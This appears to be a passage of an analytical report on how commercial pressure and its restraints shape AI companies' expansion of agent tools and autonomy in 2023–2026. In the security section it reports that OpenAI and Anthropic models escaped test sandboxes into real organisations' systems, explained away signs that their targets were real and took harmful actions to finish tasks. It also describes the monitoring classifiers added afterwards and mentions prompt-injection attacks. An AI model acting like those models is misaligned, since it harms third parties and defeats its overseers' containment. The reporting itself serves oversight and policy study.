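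Anthropic's chatbot went without code execution for 19 months without obvious lasting harm to the company, which is some evidence against a strong version of the competition premise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026), Anthropic told investors to expect roughly an 80-fold increase in annualised revenue over the two years to July 2026. However, its business customers could build code execution for themselves, so the gap may have harmed Anthropic less than it would have harmed a company that depended on its chatbot.

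Google's record on computer use is just as ambiguous. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google had released Project Mariner as a research prototype in December 2024, between 40 and 70 days after Anthropic's launch. Developers first got access through the specialised model described in Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025), and the table uses the date of that release. Google built the ability into its main Flash model only on 24 June 2026 (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*), 610 days after Anthropic's launch.

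### Copying or arriving at the same time

OpenAI almost certainly began work on Operator before Anthropic launched computer use, since the 93 days between the two launches is very little time to train and test such a product. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes Operator's model as the result of years of research. Google had a prototype by December. Three companies had working computer-use agents within about three months of one another. That would happen even without competitive pressure if they were building on the same published research and their models became good enough at about the same time.

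A rival can still affect when a company launches a product and what it looks like. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, noticed that Operator's interface closely resembled Anthropic's October demonstration. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) described AI companies as racing to get AI out of the chat box, but pointed out that people could already easily do every task in OpenAI's demonstrations without an agent. A company that launches before it has found a compelling use seems to be responding more to competitors than to customers. But OpenAI called Operator a research preview and released it partly to find out what people would do with it.

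The role of competition would be easier to prove if a company had held back a finished feature until a rival acted. The closest case involves a chatbot, not an agent. According to Techzine's *Google*, employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that Google's rush to catch up with ChatGPT had led to "ethical lapses" over Bard. These were complaints from staff, but they describe a company becoming less careful because a rival got ahead, as the argument about commercial pressure predicts.

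A much faster reaction came in July 2026. Hours after OpenAI announced that its agents had seven million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price for its Claude Fable 5 model and raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50%, according to 董, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Technical progress can't explain a response that fast. But Anthropic competed on price and quantity, and didn't give Claude new tools or remove a safety check. The higher limits let agents do more work, so they could take more actions without asking for approval for the growing number of users who had turned on auto-approval.

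*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic claimed, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public, that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Companies list every danger they can think of in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about rivals is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic's business plan, which depends on AI doing ever more of the research, is better evidence because the company is spending money on it.

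### Why long runs bring in more money

Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Usage-based customers pay for the text the model reads and writes, and an agent processes a lot of it.

Because the scaffold resends the whole conversation in every round, the model reads the early parts again and again. Suppose each round adds t tokens, the short pieces of text by which companies measure usage. Over n rounds, the model processes

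t + 2t + … + nt = t × n × (n + 1) / 2

tokens. If t is 1,000, a single answer takes 1,000 tokens, ten rounds take 55,000 and fifty rounds take 1,275,000. Companies charge much less for text that a model has recently read, so the bill grows more slowly than this, but it still grows faster than the number of rounds. A permission prompt that leaves an agent waiting overnight also delays a sale.

A fixed subscription has the opposite effect. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and each agent task costs the company 50 cents in computing (an invented figure), forty tasks use up the whole fee. A company that cared only about this month's profit would discourage subscribers from running agents.

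OpenAI did the reverse in July 2026, suspending a five-hour usage limit on several subscription plans and repeatedly resetting customers' allowances as its agents passed successive user milestones, according to ifeng's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026). Traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours, and OpenAI had to work to keep the service stable. The company was evidently paying to win users it hoped to profit from later, which fits competition better than a simple wish to earn more from each customer.

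Anthropic's spending commitments give it a further reason to want heavy use. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), it has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year from November 2026. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, so revenue has to grow considerably to cover these commitments.

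Many of Anthropic's customers have made no long-term commitment. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) notes that the company's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that it owes minimum payments for computing whether or not it uses the capacity. Once a company has to pay for the computers anyway, running another agent on them costs it little, and selling the capacity at almost any price is better than leaving it idle. This pressure disappears when computing is scarce. Anthropic says it has at times wanted more than its suppliers would provide, and an agent that runs all night then takes capacity from other customers.

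High revenue also doesn't mean high profit. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, but it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure and made an operating loss of $693 million. The loss was about 4% of revenue, whereas a year earlier it had been larger than revenue. The value premise requires an agent to earn more than an adviser after costs, and these totals can't show whether it does because they combine agents with ordinary chat.

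### Sales and users in 2026

Programming agents provide the best evidence that customers will pay for AI that acts. The table combines estimates of Claude Code's annualised revenue from DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) with user numbers for OpenAI's agents. Annualised revenue is what a product would earn in a year at its current rate.

| 2026 | Claude Code's annualised revenue | Users of OpenAI's agents |
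|---|---|---|
| February | About $2.5 billion | Under 1 million (Codex) |
| End of April | Over $10 billion | – |
| June | Over $14 billion | Over 5 million (Codex) |
| Late July | About $14.4 billion | 10 million (Codex and ChatGPT Work) |
| August | About $15.1 billion | 20 million (Codex and ChatGPT Work) |
| End of September | – | Over 35 million (Codex and ChatGPT Work) |

Claude Code's revenue rose more than fivefold in about four months, and then its growth slowed sharply. The tracking firm TickerTrends estimates that it grew by 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, while Codex grew by 20.8%. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites a Financial Times figure of $65 billion for Anthropic's annualised revenue in July. Claude Code would account for a little under a quarter of that.

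Anthropic's early lead hurt OpenAI. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets that year after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business sales. ChatGPT had also failed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. On 9 July, 73 days after the report, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, which resembled Anthropic's earlier product Cowork.

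This is the clearest example of a company losing business to a rival's agent and then offering its own agent to far more people. OpenAI had probably planned much of this expansion before April, since it had already released a desktop version of Codex in February, but the missed targets gave it good reason to hurry.

The launch was a success. InternetUA's *Кількість користувачів агентів OpenAI сягнула 10 мільйонів після запуску ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the two products had 10 million users on 21 July, nearly double the number at the start of the month. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 35% between the start of the quarter and late August, to more than $40 billion. But OpenAI introduced a better model, a new agent, a merged app and looser usage limits at about the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell which of them increased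 revenue.

The user numbers also need some care, because in July OpenAI hadn't explained how often people had to use the products to count as active, or what they had to do. Some of the new users may have been ChatGPT customers who tried a button that had just appeared in their app. By the end of September, OpenAI was reporting more than 35 million weekly users for the agents, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That was equal to about 3% of ChatGPT's more than 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom still used it mainly for answers.

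Agents have spread beyond programmers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that other office workers made up about 20% of Codex's users in June, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. They mostly used it to produce reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Inside OpenAI, Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for work.

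OpenAI's staff and paid contractors carried out that study, and, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, all its figures come from OpenAI. Some of them also measure the amount of AI output, which does not necessarily grow in proportion to useful work. For example, the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as much.

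### Agents that people stopped using

OpenAI's first general agent for consumers, ChatGPT agent, lost most of its users within a few months. It had four million weekly paying users around its launch in July 2025, about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users, and then fell below one million, according to The Information. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, from about $2.8 billion to $1.4 billion. It had expected agents to bring in a lot of money, but it badly misjudged the demand.

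One of OpenAI's internal goals was for 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. ChatGPT had about 680 million weekly users, so the goal implied about 68 million people using the agent, almost twice the number who were paying for ChatGPT.

A person familiar with the project told The Information that people didn't quite know what to do with a general browsing agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also cites slowness, unreliability, security problems and a name that was confusing because other parts of ChatGPT could also browse and run code. Better models could fix the unreliability, but they wouldn't help people who have no tasks to delegate.

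OpenAI then turned to specialised agents such as Shopping Research, which mainly helps people choose what to buy by searching for products and recommending them. This was a partial retreat from ChatGPT agent, which could buy the ingredients for a dinner party. A company under commercial pressure can evidently also move from acting for customers to advising them, if they prefer a good recommendation to an unreliable purchase.

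OpenAI also withdrew other products soon after release but, as with plugins, kept the abilities they offered. It announced the closure of Operator's website less than six months after launching it, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), and began phasing out its Atlas browser about nine months after the browser's release.

Even successful programming agents may deliver less than the amount of work they do suggests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would take more than twice as much coding activity as before.

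Amdahl's law offers a simple explanation. If writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and work such as design, review and testing takes the rest, making the coding 2.8 times as fast increases releases by 30%. The extra activity might also be small changes that users barely notice, or experiments that programmers would once have skipped.

The gap between activity and releases matters because Anthropic mostly charges for activity. A customer pays for the tokens an agent uses whether or not the work ends in a finished product, so an AI company's revenue can for a time grow much faster than the benefit to its customers. Customers without long contracts can cut their spending when they notice. Businesses already seem to watch the price. Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 8.0% of spending on Anthropic's models in July among companies that use the payment card firm Ramp, compared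 with 28.0% for the older and cheaper Opus 4.8.

### Four explanations compared

Revenue is one of at least four plausible reasons why companies gave AI systems more tools and autonomy. Models also became more capable, Anthropic argued that early release was safer, and outside developers were building agents anyway. The table lists the evidence expected if each were the main cause.

| Main cause | When companies add tools and autonomy | Where agents spread first | What happens to unprofitable agents |
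|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | When customers ask or rivals gain sales, even if the model is unreliable | Where customers pay most | Companies drop or redesign them |
| Growing ability | Soon after a model becomes good enough | Where models make the fewest mistakes | Companies keep them if they work well |
| Early release for safety | While models are weak, with a pause when they become dangerous | Where mistakes do little harm | Companies keep them while there is more to learn |
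| Outside developers | After outsiders have built something similar | Among programmers | Companies drop them and outsiders carry on |

Agents spread first in programming, which fits all four explanations. Businesses pay well for software, programmers can test an agent's work and undo many of its mistakes, and the outsiders who build agents are programmers. The success of Claude Code and Codex is therefore almost no evidence of why companies built them.

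The next places agents reached are a little more informative. OpenAI offered consumers an agent for errands in 2025 and most lost interest, while office workers took up Codex in 2026 to produce documents and analyse data. Checking a contract is harder than checking a basket of groceries, so ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. Employers' willingness to pay for work probably explains part of the difference. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the 2026 agents ran on much better models.

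Timing is more useful for telling the explanations apart. Growing ability explains computer use well, because Anthropic launched it with a newly trained model and OpenAI with a specialised one. It is a weaker explanation for changes that companies made without a new model, such as OpenAI allowing internet access in Codex 18 days after launch. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, when the product's growth had slowed and Codex was catching up. This is only weak evidence that competition prompted the change, because Anthropic had been testing auto mode since March.

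The safety argument explains Anthropic's early release of computer use, but not its decision to keep the feature in more dangerous models. Anthropic has unusual freedom to put safety before profit because it is a public benefit corporation. It is legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of other people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty permits Anthropic to give up revenue but doesn't specify how much.

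Outside developers clearly mattered in 2023, when OpenAI linked to their experiments in its plugins announcement. They had less to do with Anthropic's release of computer use. The companies Anthropic named at the launch were trying out its feature and hadn't pressured it into the release by building their own. They were also potential customers. When a developer pays to run an agent on a company's model, that activity is both outside pressure and revenue, so it often makes little sense to treat the two as rival causes.

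OpenAI's handling of unprofitable agents partly supports the revenue explanation. The company cut its forecast and changed direction when people stopped using ChatGPT agent, and it closed products that didn't catch on. But if only current revenue mattered, OpenAI might have given up on general agents after 2025. It returned to them with ChatGPT Work, presumably because it expected better models to change the result. Expected revenue can justify persisting with almost any failure, so an explanation based on it is hard to disprove.

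*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, gives two explanations for why AI is becoming more agentic. It says labs are trying to build agents because it makes business sense, since users want them and investors are excited about them. But it also argues that models become more like agents as companies train them to be more effective. If the second claim is right, a company that wanted only a better adviser might end up with a model that could act, and would then need only a small commercial reason to let it do so.

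On balance, revenue best explains which agents companies promoted, which they dropped, and why they wanted the rest to run for longer. Competition probably brought some launches forward, and OpenAI's push in July 2026 is the strongest case, but shared technical progress could also explain the delays between rivals' launches. Whether a launch lasted depended mostly on what the models could do. Customers were asking for plugins in 2023, but models often misused them and the plugin store closed. By 2026, models could do much of the work customers wanted from programming agents, and Claude Code's revenue grew fivefold in four months.

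## What holds autonomy back

Commercial pressure loosens limits on AI systems only if no stronger force opposes it. The weak-restraint premise is that security problems, liability, rules and caution don't offset the gain from agents. Even if these restraints don't stop an expansion of tools or autonomy, they may delay it or change the form it takes in products.

### Security failures and accidents

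Researchers demonstrated a working prompt injection attack on ChatGPT plugins in May 2023, and companies have connected their models to far more software since then. OpenAI still considers the problem unsolved, but argues that users should be able to decide whether to accept the risk. Prompt injection has therefore mostly changed how companies sell agents. They have added lists of permitted sites, confirmation requests and automatic reviewers, and OpenAI has also added risk labels and an optional Lockdown Mode.

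The accidents of 2026 were more serious because no attacker was involved. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. It found a fourth in August, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

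All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during hacking exercises with fictional targets. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its products. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left the connection open.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. One model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points. In a simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

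Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also built a classifier that blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person if a model seems to be trying to escape. Outside testers must now keep models off the internet by default, check the sandbox before each test and state which systems the model may touch. Most of the paused work had resumed by the end of August, though some high-risk training environments were still waiting for review.

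These rules cover tests of models with reduced safeguards, not customers' use of ordinary Claude models. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on 14 August, 15 days after disclosing the first three incidents. It had some grounds for treating its products differently. It replayed the three main incidents and found that the classifiers sold with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the auto mode classifiers two. But safeguards that catch known incidents may miss new ones, and Anthropic's testing before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

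Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice in April, before it knew about any of this, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It had decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because its own staff were using so many autonomous agents. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

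This is the best evidence in the record that security concerns can delay an expansion. Claude Code's revenue kept growing between April and June, so customers were still buying the existing product while new features waited. A company losing customers would have found the same pause much harder.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Website owners lose something when agents visit instead of people, and some have tried to keep agents out. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity went ahead and declined to have Comet identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block its assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

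In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' password-protected Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. According to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*, the judge ordered Perplexity to stay out of those accounts and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. Retail Insight Network reported that the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

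On 4 August, the appeals court overturned the order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the reasoning. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court took this to mean a person. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the user accesses Amazon and that the assistant is a tool. (In the terms used here, it is an agent.)

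The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. They noted how quickly people were adopting the technology, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Amazon tried again in September to block Perplexity and lost, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

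The decision may affect how companies build agents. An agent in the user's own browser now has some legal protection in the western states this court covers. An agent in a remote browser, such as the one in ChatGPT Work, contacts websites from the AI company's machines, and a court might treat that as access by the company. But moving an agent into the user's browser to reduce legal risk could increase the damage from a prompt injection, because that browser may already be signed in to private accounts.

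Amazon has other options. The court said that website owners can still enforce their terms of service, and the law firm Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, interference with property and unfair competition as possible claims. LinkedIn lost a similar hacking-law argument against hiQ, a company that copied data from LinkedIn's public pages, but later won $500,000 and a permanent ban because hiQ had broken its user agreement. Owners can also use technical barriers such as bot detection. So far, Amazon's resistance has barely interrupted Perplexity's agent.

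The case does little to settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the court did not decide whether a developer could be liable for its agent's actions under other areas of law. If an agent orders 200 printers instead of two, a court may have to divide the loss between the user, the shop and the developer with little precedent. Uncertain liability might make a cautious company hold back, but it also lets a less cautious company assume its share of any loss will be small. That assumption makes review look less worthwhile under the break-even rule for dropping it.

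### Restrictions that customers impose

Business customers bear more of the loss from their own agents, so they restrict what those agents can do, as ExxonMobil does with its rules for agents. AI companies sell controls for this purpose. OpenAI, for example, offers employers audit logs and role-based permissions.

Anthropic, a large user of its own agents, also restricts them. Since its security campaign in April, its computing clusters have blocked all outgoing traffic by default, and its most autonomous internal agents run in sandboxes or under auto mode's classifiers. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

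Such restrictions can speed up adoption. OpenAI loosened its limits on connectors most clearly for business customers, whose administrators can approve each tool. An employer that can block one dangerous tool has less reason to ban the whole product. Customers' caution has therefore changed the form of the expansion more than it has slowed it, and it protects only their own organisations. A company will guard its own database more carefully than the inbox of a stranger who receives its agent's emails.

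### Does a new tool require a new risk assessment?

Suppose a company releases a chat model that can only answer questions. A year later, without changing the model's weights, the company lets it send, edit and delete messages in users' email accounts. Five documents are relevant to whether the company has to assess the risks again.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The framework applies to new models. It also applies to significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, including significant new features, if earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply as a result.

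Email access could meet that test, depending on the model. If the model is poor at hacking, sending email adds little to the risk of a disaster on this scale, and OpenAI could rely on its earlier work. But a new assessment would be hard to avoid for a model that OpenAI rates High for hacking, because it could use email to trick people into giving it access. The framework mentions such deception in its description of long-range autonomy, an ability that OpenAI watches because it could make other dangers worse.

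OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Under the framework, risk assessment "may" continue after a model is released. It treats a single round of tests as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because better scaffolds may reveal more. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. For example, if one recorded reason were that the model could not contact anyone, giving it email access would be such a condition.

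Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, relies mainly on regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which cover all its released models. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy doesn't list adding a new tool to an old model as a trigger for this analysis.

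The email feature could therefore launch without a new analysis, and the next Risk Report would cover it. A report may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a tool added just after that date might not be covered by a published assessment for about seven months. The one earlier check applies if a previous report had relied on the model's lack of email access. Anthropic would then have to track the change and make a strong attempt to ensure that it didn't significantly raise the risk.

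The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Google could reasonably argue either way about whether adding email access counts, depending on what "capabilities" means. The model could already write a persuasive email, and only the product has gained the ability to send it.

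The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is the most explicit about added tools. The code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under the code, giving a model access to more tools can require a company to update its report on the model, if the change materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk. If the company makes the change deliberately, it has to finish reassessing the model before customers get the feature. For example, a company that had judged its model safe partly because the model could not send messages would have to reassess it before launching email access.

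Suppose a company adds an email feature to its model in stages. The model can read email in March, write drafts in June, send messages with the user's confirmation in September and send them without asking in December. Each step looks small. The last step adds no new tool, so a rule triggered only by new tools would not apply to it, even though it is the largest increase in autonomy.

| Framework | Email access added at once | Email access added in stages |
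|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | New assessment if earlier reports no longer apply | Same test, so the total counts only if OpenAI compares it with the original reports |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No immediate trigger; covered by the next Risk Report | Covered by each regular Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | New assessment if it is a meaningful new capability | Unclear |
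| EU code of practice | New assessment before launch if it undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | Same test, plus regular updates for the most capable models |

A test that compares the product with the original safety case can catch gradual change, but only if someone keeps making the comparison. A company that compares each version only with the previous one can judge every change insignificant. Anthropic's reporting schedule avoids this problem because it requires a report whether or not anyone thinks the changes matter, but the assessment may come after the launch. The EU code combines the test with a schedule.

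All five documents deal with disasters. An agent that deletes a customer's inbox or sends a contract to the wrong person falls far below their thresholds, so a company could follow all five and still release a feature that often does this. Ordinary mistakes like these fall to consumer law, contracts and the company's own product testing.

### How firm are the companies' own rules?

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It now says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

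Anthropic's reason is again competition. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic does promise in the policy to delay development and deployment if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The person who led the rewrite acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version moves away from "hard commitments", but points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic can also still pause when no rule requires it, as it did with product features in April.

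In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, the highest level in its framework, in a forthcoming model called Astra. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. By mid-November, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. The rule may have led to better safeguards, but it delayed the product by about three months at most.

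### The European Commission's inquiries

A regulator can impose costs that a company's own policy can't. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Anthropic's sales in October were running at about $81 billion a year. At that rate, the maximum fine would be roughly $2.4 billion, more than three times the company's operating loss for the first half of 2026.

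Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents in which their models entered outside systems. According to Stanciuc, proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission had asked both companies in October for details, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. Its spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing" their replies.

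The Commission may not have the power to act. The AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened while the companies were testing models. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already questioned the Act's reach in October. If the exemption applies, the EU's strictest rules will cover an agent that a customer uses to send email but may not cover a more dangerous one that escapes from a laboratory. Either way, an investigation of test environments would put little direct pressure on companies to remove tools from products already on sale.

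### Proposals to build something other than agents

Some researchers want to avoid the trade-off between safety and usefulness by building a different kind of AI. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would develop theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate the uncertainty of its answers. The system would have no goals of its own, so it should have no reason to mislead anyone.

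Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI could help people do research and guard against dangerous agents. As a guard, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the probability was too high. This second use fits the present market well because companies could keep selling agents while adding a more trustworthy check.

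The conversion premise is a problem for the first use. Tallinn's 2011 objection applies to any system that gives good answers, because someone can add a loop that carries them out. A Scientist AI might be much safer when used as its designers intend, but its owner would still have to prevent others from adding such a loop.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes a broader case for tool AI. He argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and that governments should prevent companies from building systems that have all three at or above the human level. His "tool AI" covers more than systems that only advise. A very capable but narrow agent, such as one that runs a chemical plant, could qualify if people could control it.

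Aguirre proposes four measures. Developers would measure and report the computing power they use to train and run models, and governments would cap it. The makers of the most dangerous systems would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. More capable systems would have to meet tougher safety requirements before anyone could build or sell them.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, also favours tool AI. He has proposed national safety standards, like those for medicines, that would require a company to show it can control a system before selling it.

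One objection to selling only AI that gives advice is that customers who want an AI that acts will go to a rival. Similarly, a country that bans agents may lose business to one that doesn't. Refusing agents would also be costly if RAND's estimate of the lost growth is roughly right. On competition between countries, Tegmark argues that nobody wins a race to build an AI that its makers can't control, so each country has its own reason to adopt standards. That argument is strong for superintelligence but much weaker for an agent that books flights, because a company that wins that race gains a profitable business.

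Aguirre argues that in ordinary markets, the law affects what is profitable. Suppose an agent earns $2 more per task than an adviser, but one agent task in 1,000 causes a $5,000 loss, an average of $5 per task. A developer that bears only 10% of the loss pays 50 cents per task, so it makes more money from the agent. If it had to pay the full $5, it would make more from the adviser. Competition wouldn't change this, because a rival under the same law would bear the same cost.

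However, if the developer could pay $1 for a human review that catches 90% of the errors, its costs would fall to $1.50 per task, and it would earn 50 cents more from a reviewed agent than from an adviser. In this invented example, full liability gives the developer a reason to restore human review, but not to return to tool AI. Aguirre would go further and protect makers of more limited, controllable systems from strict liability, which would give them an advantage over makers of general agents.

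Liability also can't deter a company from risking a loss far larger than it could pay. Aguirre's limits on computing power are meant for such cases. He considers them enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. The limits would require more international agreement than exists now, and he accepts that the political will is missing.

### Keeping the strongest models back

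AI companies were already showing some restraint in late 2026 without such laws. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been hard to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

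If the report is right, this is substantial evidence against a strong version of the weak-restraint premise. Both companies have eager customers and large computing bills, so holding back a better model costs them sales. But a company that keeps a model from customers can still profit by using it for its own research. It may then give the model more autonomy than any customer would get, with fewer outsiders able to see what goes wrong. Anthropic's policy addresses this possibility by requiring Risk Reports to cover any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research.
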